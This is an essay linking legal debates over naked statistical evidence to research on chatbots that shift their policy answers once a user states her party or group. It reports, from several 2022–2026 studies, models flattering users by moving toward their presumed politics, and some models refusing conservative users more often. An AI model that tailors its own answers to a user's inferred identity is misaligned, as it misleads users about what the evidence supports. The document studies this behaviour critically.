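# Treating a user's demographic or political identity as statistical evidence

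## The question and the legal puzzle behind it

Chatbot users often mention their age, occupation, religion or political party before they ask for anything. This information is useful for some requests, since good pension advice at 25 differs from good pension advice at 60. It is less clearly useful on contested questions of public policy, because whether a tax is a good idea does not seem to depend on who is asking. A chatbot that gives a conservative one answer and a progressive another is treating group membership as evidence, either about what the user believes or about what is true. This raises the questions of how good that evidence is and whether the user has grounds to object to its use. Courts have faced a similar problem since at least the 1940s, when a Massachusetts court had to decide whether a company's sole franchise for a bus line on a street could prove that a particular bus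 belonged to the company.

### One question asked three ways

Suppose a user asks whether the United States should raise its federal minimum wage to $15 an hour. She might begin with "As a conservative Republican, I want your view on the following question." She might leave out her politics and say only that she thinks the answer is no. Or she might say that she opposes the increase because pay and rents in her county are about half those in Seattle, so a wage floor that Seattle employers would hardly notice could close the diner where she works.

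The opening words of the Republican version come from an experiment in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (Törnberg and Schimmel, 2026). Törnberg and Schimmel placed them before questions from opinion surveys and political tests, and the answers of all six language models they tested moved to the right. "Conservative Republican" is a *group label* here, meaning information that a user belongs to a demographic or political group, given without an opinion or argument on the question asked. "I think the answer is no" is a *bare opinion*, a view without reasons. The remarks about Seattle and the diner are *the user's reasons*.

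Party and ideology are unusual group labels because they are already about politics. *Framing the Narrative* (Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues, 2026) separates them from other labels in an experiment that puts a short user biography before an unchanged survey question. A stated ideology tells the model the user's politics directly, whereas race, gender, age and education are only statistically associated with them. But even a user who identifies as a conservative Republican has not given her view on the minimum wage, and she could still favor raising it.

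Two inferences lead from a user's group label to a changed answer. The *first inference* is from the label to her *predicted opinion*, the view a system expects her to hold because of the label. For example, a system might infer that a user probably opposes a $15 minimum wage because she is a conservative Republican. The *second inference* is from her opinion, predicted or stated, to the right answer. In this example, the system would infer that a $15 minimum wage is probably a bad idea because she opposes it. A model need not make these inferences in order, and its training may simply have tied the label to the answer. But anyone who defends the changed answer as a response to evidence has to defend both inferences, or only the second if the user states her opinion herself.

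A label can also change a reply without changing the answer. A chatbot told that the user is a Republican might take its examples from small businesses, soften its tone, or skip explaining what her party stands for. If she asks how Republicans divide on the issue, it can report the polls, and the accuracy of that report doesn't depend on who reads it. These adjustments may deserve criticism too, but the dispute is about changes in the answer the model gives as its own. Such a change is an *identity-only shift* when the group label alone produces it. It is an *opinion-only shift* when the user's stated view produces it with no label present. Either can be smaller than a reversal. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues score answers on a five-point scale, so a move from strong to mild support also counts. The common term *sycophancy* means a model's tendency to fit its answers to the user's stated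 or presumed views more than the evidence warrants, so whether an identity-only shift is sycophantic depends on how much of a shift the group label warrants.

A *credence* is a degree of confidence in a claim, from 0 to 1. The *likelihood ratio* of a piece of evidence is its probability if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false. To update a credence, one converts it to odds and multiplies the odds by the likelihood ratio. Suppose a model starts with a credence of .5, or odds of 1 to 1, that a user opposes raising the minimum wage to $15, and that 40 percent of opponents and 10 percent of supporters would call themselves conservative Republicans. If the user uses that label, the likelihood ratio is 4, so the odds become 4 to 1 and the credence rises to .8. If the label were equally common in both groups, the ratio would be 1 and the credence would stay at .5. This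 calculation concerns only the first inference, about the user's view. The claim that a $15 minimum wage is bad policy is separate, and the label's likelihood ratio for that claim cannot be inferred from the ratio of 4.

### The gatecrashers, the bus and the prison yard

In an American civil suit, the plaintiff must prove her case by a "preponderance of the evidence", which lawyers usually take to mean a probability above .5. Criminal conviction requires proof "beyond reasonable doubt", commonly estimated at 90 to 95 percent (Gardiner, *Legal Burdens of Proof and Statistical Evidence*). On this reading, a standard of proof is a threshold of credence, and any evidence that raises credence in the claim above that threshold should be enough.

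In *The Probable and the Provable* (1977), the British philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen imagined a rodeo where the organizers count 1,000 people in the seats but only 499 have paid. They issued no tickets, and nobody can testify whether a given spectator, A, paid or climbed the fence. The probability that A did not pay is therefore .501, so the organizers should apparently win a suit against him for the price of admission. Cohen found it "manifestly unjust" that A should lose when the agreed probability that he had paid was as high as .499. The same argument applies to every other spectator, so the organizers might recover 1,000 admissions while conceding that 499 people have already paid.

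So that the puzzle doesn't depend on a margin as thin as .501, Blome-Tillmann, in *Sensitivity, Causality, and Statistical Evidence in Courts of Law*, supposes that only 300 of the 1,000 spectators paid, which makes it .7 probable that a spectator called John is a gatecrasher. He then describes a second suit, in which there is no count of the crowd but a local police officer reports seeing John climb the fence. Because eyewitnesses make mistakes, he uses a published estimate to calculate that a positive identification raises a credence of .5 to .77, a likelihood ratio of a little over 3. He rounds this down to .7 to match the first suit. Courts would still find against John on the officer's testimony but not on the count.

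The bus case comes from a real lawsuit. At about one in the morning on February 6, 1941, Betty Smith was driving along Main Street in Winthrop, Massachusetts, toward Winthrop Highlands, when an oncoming bus forced her to the right and she hit a parked car. She could describe the bus only as a "great big, long, wide affair". But she could show that the Rapid Transit company held the only franchise for a bus line on Main Street, and that its timetable had a bus leaving Winthrop Highlands at 12:45 for a half-hour run along that street. The trial judge directed a verdict for the company, so the jury never weighed this evidence, and the state's highest court agreed. Justice Spalding (1945), in *Smith v. Rapid Transit, Inc*, pointed out that private or chartered buses could use the street too. He wrote that the mathematical chances perhaps somewhat favored Smith's claim, but "This was not enough."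 He applied a test from an earlier Massachusetts case, which required the evidence to produce "actual belief" in the minds of the tribunal.

No percentage came up in *Smith*, and Spalding conceded only that the chances "perhaps" favored Smith "somewhat". *A Ride on the Blue Bus* (2001), a draft book chapter on the case, argues that her evidence put the probability well above .5, since nobody claimed there was anything close to an even chance that a stray charter bus was responsible. The case is therefore a less clear-cut precedent than its fame suggests, and philosophers discuss a simplified version. In the chapter's version, a Blue Bus Company runs 80 percent of the buses in town, a bus hits a car at night, nobody can identify the bus, and the other elements of the claim are undisputed. The chapter predicts that most American courts would still deny recovery.

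Yet a verdict for the plaintiff would appear to minimize the risk of a mistaken decision, as Shaviro observes in *Statistical Probability Evidence and the Appearance of Justice*. If a hundred such accidents came to court and blue buses had caused eighty of them, always denying recovery would get eighty cases wrong, while always granting it would get twenty wrong.

*Statistical Evidence, Sensitivity, and the Legal Value of Knowledge* (Enoch, Spectre and Fisher, 2012) compares two versions of the Blue Bus case with equal numbers. In one, the company owns roughly 70 percent of the buses; in the other, a witness who is roughly 70 percent reliable identifies the bus as the company's. The law readily accepts the witness's testimony but typically refuses to rely on the market share. Yet the testimony also rests on a frequency, since about thirty of every hundred buses she would identify as the company's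 belong to someone else. Gardiner gives a similar example with taxis, in which the law favors the evidence more likely to be wrong. A firm that owns 75 percent of the taxis escapes liability when market share is the only evidence. But if two firms each own half the taxis, and a witness who identifies colors correctly 70 percent of the time reports a red one, the firm with red taxis is much more likely to lose, even though the chance of error is 30 percent rather than 25.

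In criminal cases, the bare probability can be even higher. Harvard's *Prison Yard*, a problem for law students, describes 25 identically dressed prisoners in a yard with one guard. A distant witness sees one prisoner break away and hide in a shed while the other 24 kill the guard. The hidden man then rejoins the rest. The prosecutor indicts prisoner #1, and the only evidence against him is the .96 probability that he was one of the killers. The problem then adds testimony from prisoner #2 that he was the man in the shed. If he is telling the truth, #1 is guilty. But each of the 24 killers has a motive to tell the same story, and if all of them would tell it, the testimony has a likelihood ratio of 1 and does not change the .96 probability.

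Charles Nesson, the legal scholar who introduced the case, saw that this was odd. In the 1979 article excerpted in Harvard's *Prison Yard (1979)*, he asked why a court should throw out the "high likelihood but starkly numerical case" but send cases built on self-serving testimony to the jury. He thought a court might send the prison yard case to the jury even if the yard had originally held only two prisoners, if the prosecutor had some further evidence that distinguished the defendant.

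Bolinger's *Explaining the Justificatory Asymmetry between Statistical & Individualized Evidence* presents the puzzle through two cases. In the first, 95 of 100 prisoners in a yard assault a guard, and the state prosecutes Alex because he was there. In the second, one prisoner attacks a guard, and a witness who is right 85 percent of the time in similar conditions identifies Alex. Three judgments seem true: the statistical evidence in the first case makes Alex's guilt more probable than the witness's testimony does in the second, the statistical evidence is not enough to establish his guilt, and the testimony is enough. These judgments cannot all be true if the strength of evidence is just the probability it confers.

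This is the *proof paradox*. The frequency in the yard is *naked statistical evidence*, evidence about an individual that consists only of a frequency in a group to which the individual belongs. The witness's report is *individualized evidence*, which is connected to the particular case. Enoch and colleagues warn that these terms name the difference without explaining it, since the market share also indicates something about the individual bus. Psychologists have confirmed the reaction experimentally and call it the Wells effect, as Ross notes in *Justice in Epistemic Gaps*. Its justification is disputed, with proposals ranging from a missing causal link to the consequences of error, and Ross is among those who think that courts should sometimes rule on statistics alone.

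### From the courtroom to the chatbot

The first inference has the same structure as the suit against John. Bolinger calls this reasoning *actuarial inference*: one takes the frequency of a trait in a group and, without better information about a particular member, adopts that frequency as one's credence that she has the trait. Here, conservative Republicans take the place of the spectators, and opposition to a $15 minimum wage takes the place of gatecrashing. If 80 percent of the group oppose the rise, the user probably opposes it in the same sense that John probably climbed the fence. A Republican who favors the rise is in the position of the 300 people who paid, because the inference treats her the same as everyone else in her group. The user's own statement of what she thinks plays the role of the police officer.

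Unlike climbing the fence, however, opposing a wage floor is not a wrong, so a mistaken prediction does not brand her a wrongdoer or make her liable for damages. Some of the unease about the legal cases surely comes from the thought of an innocent person being held liable. That concern does not apply here, but other sources of the unease might. The passage that Spalding quoted in *Smith* includes two examples in which nobody is on trial. The fact that colored cars of the current year outnumber black ones does not warrant a finding that an undescribed car is colored, and the fact that only a minority of men die of cancer does not warrant a finding that a particular man did not. If those examples are sound, relying on bare frequencies is a problem even when nobody is accused of anything.

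The model can also hedge, whereas a court must return a verdict. A court that puts the company's liability at .8 awards the plaintiff everything or nothing. It does not award $800 on a claim of $1,000, which *A Ride on the Blue Bus* presents as the statistician's solution. The same paper gives everyday examples, such as the hockey referee who is 75 percent sure of a foul and cannot impose three quarters of a penalty. Ross, in *Recent work on the proof paradox*, contrasts courts, which have to treat the defendant as liable or let him go, with individuals, who can hold a hedged belief and act on it. A chatbot can likewise treat the user as probably opposed to the rise and write with both possibilities in view. How much this helps depends on the format, because the model has to choose, as a court does, when a user demands a yes or a no or a survey item has fixed options.

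The user is also present, so a chatbot can usually get better information by asking. Cohen had to stipulate that there could be no testimony about A, since otherwise the sensible course would have been to hear it. Bolinger's definition similarly applies only when better information is absent. Perhaps more importantly, a chatbot can answer the minimum-wage question without forming any view of what the user thinks about it, whereas a court cannot decide the organizers' suit without deciding whether A paid. The chatbot therefore doesn't have the need that leads courts to rely on imperfect evidence.

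The last difference is how much the inference settles. If the bus belonged to the company, and negligence and injury are already beyond dispute, the case is over. But even certainty that the user opposes a $15 minimum wage would leave her question open, unless her opposition is itself evidence about wages and jobs. Her remarks about rents and the diner do concern the minimum wage, and a model can weigh them without knowing anything about her group. The courtroom cases therefore bear on inferring her opinion from her group, but not on inferring an answer from her opinion. A rule taken straight from them, to prefer individualized evidence to bare frequencies, would require the chatbot to ask the user for her opinion before adapting to it, but would not settle whether it should adapt at all.

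## What chatbots do when told only who is asking

To measure an identity-only shift, a researcher asks a model the same question twice and changes only what the prompt reveals about the user. *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (Perez et al., 2022) was an early example that used invented user biographies. It found that models often gave the answer the user would prefer, and that training on human ratings of responses could strengthen this tendency. The models it tested are long out of date, but later experiments have refined the method and can now separate the effect of a political label from the effects of age, race, and opinions the user states.

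### One sentence about the user's politics

Törnberg and Schimmel tested how chatbots answer when a user says in a single sentence that she is a conservative Republican or a progressive Democrat. In April 2026 they tested GPT-4o, GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-R1. Most of the questions came from surveys that the Pew Research Center, an American polling organization, ran between 2017 and 2021. The rest came from two political quizzes. The models first answered every question with no introduction from the user. They then answered both quizzes and the 500 Pew questions with the widest partisan gaps under six conditions, which differed only in how the user introduced herself. The two rounds produced 30,990 responses.

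Pew recorded how Democratic-leaning and Republican-leaning Americans answered each question, so Törnberg and Schimmel could calculate which party a model's answer was closer to. Suppose a question has three options in order: favor, unsure, oppose. Among Democrats, 60 percent answer "favor", 30 percent "unsure" and 10 percent "oppose", and the percentages are reversed for Republicans. If the model answers "favor", 30 percent of Democrats are one step away and 10 percent are two steps away, so the average distance for Democrats is 0.5 steps. For Republicans it is 1.5. Dividing by the largest possible distance, two steps, gives 0.25 and 0.75, so the answer counts as closer to the Democrats.

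When users said nothing about themselves, the models were closer to Democrats on 70 to 77 percent of the 500 questions. When the user identified as a conservative Republican, this share fell to between 14 and 43 percent, depending on the model. GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1, which work through a problem at length before answering, fell furthest, to 14 or 15 percent. The longer of the two quizzes, the Political Compass Test, gave a similar result on a scale from -2 (left) to +2 (right). GPT-5 went from about -1.07 to +0.47, and only GPT-4o stayed on the left, moving from -1.12 to -0.50. So a user who gave only her party would often have received the opposite answer rather than a softer version of the same one.

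The progressive introduction had much less effect, raising the share of answers closer to Democrats to between 85 and 93 percent. Measured by distance, answers moved toward the user's party by an average of 0.081 for the Republican and 0.010 for the Democrat, so Törnberg and Schimmel say the rightward shift is eight times larger. All six models show this asymmetry, so its direction is solid, but the figure of eight is unreliable because it comes from dividing by a number close to zero. A regression on the individual answers puts the ratio at about 13. When Törnberg and Schimmel ran the questions three more times, the average leftward shift over the four runs was zero, which left the ratio undefined. The contrast is milder when measured by the share of answers closer to each party, which changed by 28 to 62 percentage points toward Republicans and 10 to 17 toward Democrats.

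They attribute this to a ceiling effect. A model that already gives Democratic answers to three quarters of the questions has little room to move left and a lot of room to move right. They also argue that a fixed left-wing ideology should make a model harder to move, yet the models that started furthest left moved furthest right for the Republican (a correlation of +.80) and least for the Democrat (-.79). Six models are very few for a correlation. The +.80 would also be expected if every model ended up giving roughly the stock Republican answer, because the ones that started furthest left would then have moved furthest, whatever the cause.

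That matters because the introduction is ambiguous. A model might interpret "As a conservative Republican, I want your view" as a request to answer the way a conservative Republican would. The shift would then come from following that request, not from any inference about the user or the policy. Törnberg and Schimmel accept that some of this almost certainly happens but doubt that it explains everything. One of their reasons is the correlation of +.80, but for the reason just given, following a request would explain that correlation about as well.

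Their other reason comes from a test in which they asked the models the 30 most partisan questions, first for the option "the person asking this question wants to hear" and then for the model's own answer.

| How the user introduces herself | Answers closer to Democrats (500 questions, range over models) | Asker thought to want the Democratic answer (30 questions, average) |
|---|---|---|
| No introduction | 70–77% | 75% |
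| Progressive Democrat | 85–93% | 87% |
| Conservative Republican | 14–43% | 19% |

The last column almost directly measures the first inference. Given the label, the models readily predict an opinion, and their predictions and answers change together. This does not prove that the prediction causes the answer, and Törnberg and Schimmel treat the models' replies as behavior, not as a reliable report of how they reach their answers.

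They also conclude from the 75 percent in the top row that if models already assume an asker who wants Democratic answers, part of the left-wing lean measured in earlier studies is an adaptation to an imagined user. This is possible, but a model might equally assume that the asker agrees with it. When Törnberg and Schimmel asked for a description of the likely asker, 94 percent of 353 replies described a researcher, pollster or the like. The descriptions averaged 3.9 on a scale from 1 (very liberal) to 7 (very conservative), almost exactly in the middle. Someone in the middle would have no obvious reason to want the Democratic answer three times out of four.

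All six of these models came out before the middle of 2026. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues tested ten models, including GPT-6 Luna and Claude Haiku 5.5, both released in the autumn of 2026. They took questions from national election surveys in the United States, Britain and Australia, and their biographies stated the user's politics as a fact about her, without the ambiguous "as a". Answers to liberal and conservative users still differed, by 0.61 points on a five-point scale for Claude Haiku 5.5 and 0.68 for GPT-6 Luna. Among the open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, the gap ranged from 0.83 for Command A to 1.48 for Qwen 3.6 27B. Qwen 3.6 is also a 2026 model, so a recent release does not by itself mean a small shift.

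Some newer models also declined to answer. Claude Haiku 5.5 gave no usable rating to 17.9 percent of the biography prompts on the first attempt. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite answered only 59 percent even after repeated attempts, and it failed to answer conservative users more often than liberal ones. Macmillan-Scott and colleagues therefore left Gemini out of this comparison, which is reasonable for measuring a shift in answers. But refusing one group more often than another also treats users differently, and that difference does not show up in an average of the answers given.

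*LLMs Are Ideological Chameleons* (2026), a Brazilian study by Soares and colleagues, reports the same kind of shift toward a user's declared left-wing or right-wing ideology, according to Macmillan-Scott and colleagues' review of earlier work.

### Labels that leave politics out

A user's race, gender, age and education had little effect on the chatbots' answers compared with ideology. Before collecting their data, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues had predicted that these four characteristics would have similar but smaller effects, and the prediction mostly failed. Their 2,700 biographies varied the four together with ideology, and they calculated how much of the variation in answers each characteristic accounted for after allowing for the others. For the open-weight models, ideology accounted for between 12 and 37 percent, and no other characteristic accounted for more than 2 percent. For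 Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna, nothing apart from ideology reached 1 percent. Several of the small effects of race and age were no longer statistically significant under a stricter test.

The design may understate how much demographics alone affect a model's answers. If a biography says that the user is a liberal, her age adds little to a guess about her politics, so the model may not use it. It might use her age if she mentioned only that she is 70.

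Törnberg and Schimmel have some evidence on users like her. In a side experiment on the 30 most partisan questions, they introduced the user as "an ordinary American answering a survey", a student doing civics homework, or a retiree who had received a survey in the mail. The ordinary American and the retiree moved the answers slightly away from the Democrats, by 0.035 and 0.032 on the distance measure, and the student made practically no difference. The conservative Republican moved them by 0.47 on the same questions. Older Americans are more often conservative, so the small rightward shift for the retiree might come from a first inference. Or the retiree and the ordinary American may just be closer to a neutral asker than no introduction is, and Törnberg and Schimmel leave the question open.

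Employers fall somewhere in between. When the user said she was a researcher at the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, the answers moved right, though less than for a self-described Republican. When she said she was a researcher at the progressive Center for American Progress, they moved slightly left. Neither introduction states the user's politics, but each comes close. In these experiments, the size of the shift roughly follows how much the label reveals about politics. This pattern is what we would expect if the models were drawing the first inference sensibly, with a likelihood ratio near 1 for gender and far from 1 for party, but it is not evidence for the second inference.

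### When the user also states an opinion

Unlike these experiments, *How Identity and Opinion Shape Political Sycophancy in LLMs* (Fu, Meng and colleagues, 2026) compares the effect of a user's label with the effect of the opinions she states. The researchers wrote 450 policy dilemmas with help from GPT-4.1, covering the economy, welfare, energy, technology and diplomacy, and turned each into a short news item containing facts that each side could cite. In one, a city raises its minimum wage, the hourly earnings of low-wage workers rise by 20 percent, and 12 percent of small businesses report moving to neighboring areas within a year. Thirteen models had to comment on each item in at most 200 words.

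Each model did this under four conditions: with the news alone, with a description of the user's group, with a first-person statement of the user's opinion, and with both. Three language models, acting as judges, scored each comment from -10 (left) to +10 (right). The shift is the difference between a comment's score and the score with the news alone.

The group description moved all 13 models toward the group's politics. Kimi-K2.5 and GLM-4.7 moved the most, by up to 9 points right for right-wing groups and 7 points left for left-wing ones. A stated opinion also moved most of the models, but the ones it affected most were different. Fu and colleagues measured the distance between how far right and how far left each signal could move a model. For Llama 3.3 70B, this was 4.6 points with the group description and 10.3 with the opinion. For Kimi-K2.5, it was 15.8 with the group description and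 -5.2 with the opinion, the negative value meaning that the model moved away from the user's stated view.

Across all 13 models, the two rankings are nearly opposite, with a rank correlation of -0.76 (1 means the same order and -1 the exact reverse). Thirteen models are too few to establish that the most label-sensitive models are generally the least opinion-sensitive, but they are enough to show that one kind of sycophancy does not predict the other. Kimi-K2.5 argues with users who state their opinions but goes along with users when it has only a description of them, so a test that used only stated opinions would make it seem fairly independent.

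The design limits what the comparison can show because the users give reasons along with their opinions. In the minimum-wage case, the right-leaning user points to the businesses that moved and asks whether the raise was worth the cost, while the left-leaning user points to the 20 percent gain in earnings. These reasons add no facts to the news item the model already has. A model that moves toward the user's view could be giving in to her or giving more weight to a consideration she stressed, and the score doesn't distinguish between the two.

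The "identity" also includes the group's opinions. Fu and colleagues took their nine groups from a typology of American voters that Pew published in 2021. Its description of Faith and Flag Conservatives gives their median age, race and religion, but it also says that 75 percent favor military strength over diplomacy and that the group strongly supports Donald Trump. Military spending is one of the dilemma topics. On such a topic, the description supplies the frequency that the first inference needs, so the model does not have to rely on a stereotype. These results therefore belong with those for explicit political labels, and they do not show what a model would do if told only that a user was white, religious and 57.

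When a model received both the description and the opinion, its answer usually shifted little more than it did with whichever of the two had the larger effect alone. In most cases the answer moved toward the opinion. But when a user from a group called Committed Conservatives made a left-leaning argument, Kimi-K2.5's answer moved 6.9 points to the right and GPT-OSS-120B's moved 6.8. In the gatecrasher case, this would be like ruling against John based on the crowd count after a police officer had testified that he paid. If the result holds up, it is the most troubling one in the paper, because there is no need to guess the opinion of a user who has just stated it.

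This result should be treated with care, however, because GPT-4.1 wrote these statements in the voice of each group and did not always manage to argue the side the group would normally oppose. In one example from Fu and colleagues, a left-wing user who is supposed to argue the right-leaning side on parental leave ends by asking whether it is time to make paid leave "a right, not a favor". Human raters could identify the intended side of the statements written without a group voice, but Fu and colleagues report no such check for the statements with one. If some of the Committed Conservatives' left-leaning arguments drifted back to the right, a model that moved right was in fact following the user. The three judges also agreed least in this condition, with rank correlations between pairs as low as .38, and Fu and colleagues advise caution about the exact figures.

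The judges also marked whether a comment showed visible signs of bias. With the news alone, 18 percent of comments treated a single position as the only defensible one. The figure was 30 percent with a group description, 38 percent with an opinion and 49 percent with both. The shares of comments that left out one side's facts or arguments were 9, 20, 28 and 39 percent, in the same order. The group description thus raised each figure by about three fifths as much as the opinion did. Fu and colleagues conclude that a shift caused by identity is harder to notice, because the comment still looks balanced while its position has moved. The user has also expressed no preference, so she has no particular reason to suspect that the model is catering to her.

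This worry about users seems right, but the averages leave out a lot. On economic questions, a group description raised the first kind of bias in Kimi-K2.5's comments from 26 to 59 percent, which is not a subtle change. The prompt also told the models not to mention the user's persona or social category. Without that instruction, a chatbot might say that it was writing with a conservative reader in mind, and the user could then discount what it said.

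The results also depend on the judges, and two of the three were among the 13 models being tested. Fu and colleagues had three volunteers from their laboratory rate 100 of the comments, and these ratings had a correlation of .63 with the judges' average, a moderate level of agreement. All 100 comments came from the condition with both signals, where the judges disagreed most. This made it a hard test of the judges, but no human rater has checked the comments written for users with a group description alone. For those comments, the judges' ratings of the size of the shift agreed more closely, with rank correlations of .62 or more.

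### Users who do not introduce themselves

Few people open a conversation by naming their party, but their politics may show in other ways, such as their choice of words. In another part of their study, Macmillan-Scott and colleagues did not describe the user and changed only terms such as "undocumented migrants" and "illegal immigrants". On average, the two wordings produced answers 0.74 points apart on the five-point scale, about as far apart as GPT-6 Luna's answers to liberal and conservative users. Such words carry assumptions about the subject, so a model may have been responding to those assumptions and not to a guess about the user.

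A chatbot that remembers past conversations has much more information about the user. In *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs* (Jain, Park and colleagues, 2026), a study led from MIT, 38 American college students used a chatbot for two weeks for whatever they would normally ask. They made 90 queries each on average, about lab reports, budgets, recipes and much else. The researchers then asked two models, Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4.1 Mini, to explain one possible government policy on each of ten topics, such as abortion, taxes and immigration. Each student saw one explanation written with their conversation history and one written without it, and wasn't told which was which. They rated how close each explanation came to their own views on a scale from 1 to 4.

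The history alone made no significant difference to these ratings. They depended on whether the model could work out the student's politics. Jain and colleagues had each model write a paragraph guessing the student's views, and the students graded the guesses. Seventy-one percent rated GPT-4.1 Mini's guess at least somewhat accurate, and 45 percent said the same of Claude's. When a model had a very accurate picture of a student, its explanations were closer to her views by about 0.4 points for Claude and 0.25 for GPT-4.1 Mini than when it had no picture at all. The students' gender, and whether they called themselves liberal, had no significant effect.

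This study and the experiments with labels measure different things, so their results can differ without contradiction. Jain and colleagues knew the students' gender and politics from a questionnaire, but the models saw only the conversations, many of which contained nothing political, so the questionnaire responses could not affect the models' answers. With 38 people, 17 of them liberals, the study could also have missed a moderate effect, and it didn't look at race or age. It did find that a model can predict a user's opinion without any label, and that when it does, its answers tend to match the user better.

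We cannot tell from the ratings whether models adapt only when they know the user well. Suppose a model wrongly takes a conservative student for a progressive and writes its explanation to suit. She will rate the explanation as further from her views, which counts as less mirroring, although the model adapted to her just as much as it would have after a correct guess. Because the scale of understanding ran from very inaccurate to very accurate, the same link between accuracy and match would appear if the models adapted to all their guesses, right or wrong. In 48 percent of the pairs, the student rated the two explanations differently, and Jain and colleagues observe that this happened with some students whose politics the model could not summarize correctly.

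One pair of replies from the survey shows how little evidence a model may use to guess a user's politics. The conversation had been about topics like data analysis and laboratory results. One reply stated that there was no basis for any inference about politics. The other described the user as a pragmatic person with a "centrist mindset" because she paid attention to accurate data.

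## The case for treating group membership as evidence

A person's declared party is a good clue to her politics, unlike her care with laboratory data. Some philosophers and legal scholars hold that anyone who has a good clue should use it, even if it is only a group statistic. This is a minority view in the debate about courts, where most writers think a statistic should never decide a case on its own. But the view rests on a principle that few people reject, and if it is right, a chatbot does nothing wrong merely by drawing conclusions from a group label.

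### Using all the evidence

Under what philosophers call the requirement of total evidence, a rational person's credence in a claim takes account of everything they know that bears on it. Krauss, in *Against the Alleged Insufficiency of Statistical Evidence*, finds a version of this principle in American law, where the Federal Rules of Evidence admit all relevant evidence unless some other rule forbids it. Krauss concludes that anyone who wants to discount a statistic has to justify doing so. A good justification would be that the number is wrong or likely to mislead. But most people who object to naked statistical evidence accept that the number is accurate, and Krauss points out that crime victims and injured plaintiffs are harmed by the errors that result from setting it aside.

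Ignoring an accurate group statistic can make a system's predictions worse on average. Suppose that 80 of every 100 conservative Republicans oppose a $15 minimum wage, and that a system must state its credence that one of them does. Its penalty is the square of the gap between that credence and the truth, which counts as 1 if she opposes the increase and 0 if she doesn't. A system that ignores the label and stays at .5 incurs a penalty of .25 for every user. A system that uses .8 incurs .04 for each of the 80 opponents and .64 for each of the other 20, an average of .16. No other single credence does better for this group. If the group were evenly split, using the label would leave the credence at .5 and the penalty unchanged. So ignoring the label can never lower the average penalty as long as the frequencies are right, which can't be assumed for a stereotype that nobody has checked against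 a survey.

Applied to courts, this way of thinking leads to *legal probabilism*, the thesis that legal standards of proof are best understood as probabilities. Hedden and Colyvan's *Legal Probabilism* (2019) defends the thesis and rejects the idea that bare statistics pose a special paradox for it. On this view, the rodeo organizers have proved their case against John with the crowd count alone, and the widespread feeling that they haven't should be explained as another unreliable intuition about probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Legal Probabilism* lists naked statistical evidence as a key challenge to the thesis. It also lists the problem of choosing a *reference class*, the group whose frequency is applied to an individual, since everyone belongs to many groups with different frequencies.

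In *Profiles, Probabilities, and Stereotypes* (2003), the legal scholar Frederick Schauer defended reasoning from group membership, both in court and well beyond it. People and institutions constantly rely on generalizations that have exceptions. Schauer argued that a generalization is unsound if it has no statistical basis, but not merely because it has exceptions.

Krauss leaves open whether statistics lack something that other evidence has. Judith Jarvis Thomson, for example, wanted a causal link between the evidence and the fact, as when a witness reports a red cab because the cab was red. Krauss replies that even if knowledge requires this link, Thomson gives no principled reason why a verdict should. Sarah Moss argues that a civil jury must know that the defendant is probably liable. Krauss finds no such requirement in model jury instructions from several federal circuits, which require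 only that the claim be more likely true than not. Lara Buchak objects that blaming someone requires a full belief, which statistics often cannot produce. Krauss doubts that civil trials assign blame in Buchak's sense.

These replies work even better for a chatbot's guess about a user's opinion, because the guess involves no blame. A credence of .8 is enough if the system only needs to decide which objections to address first. The case for the first inference is therefore strong, as long as the frequency is accurate and the system treats its conclusion as a probability.

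A chatbot that relies on the label and neglects the rest of the conversation violates the same principle, because it is not using all its evidence. Fu and colleagues found that Kimi-K2.5 shifted rightward for conservatives who had just argued for the left, which may be an example if those arguments really did lean left. The scoring example rewards only better guesses about what the user thinks, so the score would be the same whether a $15 minimum wage destroyed a million jobs or none.

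### When individual proof is impossible

Krauss argues mostly that rejecting statistical evidence reduces accuracy. Ross adds that it can be unjust to people who can never obtain better evidence, and he relies on two groups of real lawsuits to show this.

The first group of cases concerns workers who developed mesothelioma, a painful and often fatal disease, after inhaling asbestos dust. Many had worked for several employers, each of which had negligently failed to protect them. According to a medical theory popular at the time, a single fiber could cause the disease, so one employer was responsible, but nobody could find out which. These claims failed because a worker normally had to prove that he would not have fallen ill without a particular employer's negligence. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, began to make an exception.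 As Ross reads the later cases, they eventually allowed a worker to recover in full from any employer that had materially increased his risk, and that employer could seek contributions from the others.

The second group concerns DES, a synthetic estrogen that doctors gave to pregnant women to prevent miscarriages. About thirty years later, the public learned that the drug had caused cancer in some of their daughters. Several companies had made it without testing it responsibly, and after so long a daughter could not find out whose pills her mother had taken. In *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories*, a California court made the companies liable in proportion to their market share, although there was no other evidence of which one had caused the harm.

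Ross calls such a situation an *epistemic gap*. Someone has wrongfully suffered harm, the possible culprits form a known group, and the victim cannot get the usual kind of evidence about which of them did it. In these cases, a ban on bare statistics means that the defendants always win. Lord Bingham acknowledged in *Fairchild* that making an employer pay for a disease it might not have caused could be unjust, but he thought that leaving the worker with nothing was much worse.

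Ross extends the argument to the Blue Bus case, in which Blue Bus runs 65 percent of the buses and its competitor, Red Bus, runs 35 percent. If the court dismisses the suit, the injured pedestrian bears the whole loss. If it divides the damages by market share, Red Bus wrongly pays 35 percent when a blue bus was responsible, and Blue Bus wrongly pays 65 percent when a red bus was. Either error is smaller than leaving the pedestrian with the entire loss, and over many accidents each company would pay for roughly the harm it caused. The companies can also bear the cost more easily than a pedestrian can, and the prospect of paying gives them a reason to drive more carefully. Ross concedes that this case is harder than the other two because only one of the bus companies was negligent, whereas every asbestos employer and drug maker was. He would also let a company show that its market share exaggerates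 its responsibility.

It is hard to find an epistemic gap in an ordinary chatbot conversation, since the user can state her own opinion and loses no compensation if the model never learns it. In some cases, ignoring a label would deprive a user of something. A 60-year-old who wants pension advice and gets an answer written for people of all ages has a reasonable complaint. But her age bears directly on which pension is good for her, so the model does not need to guess her opinions.

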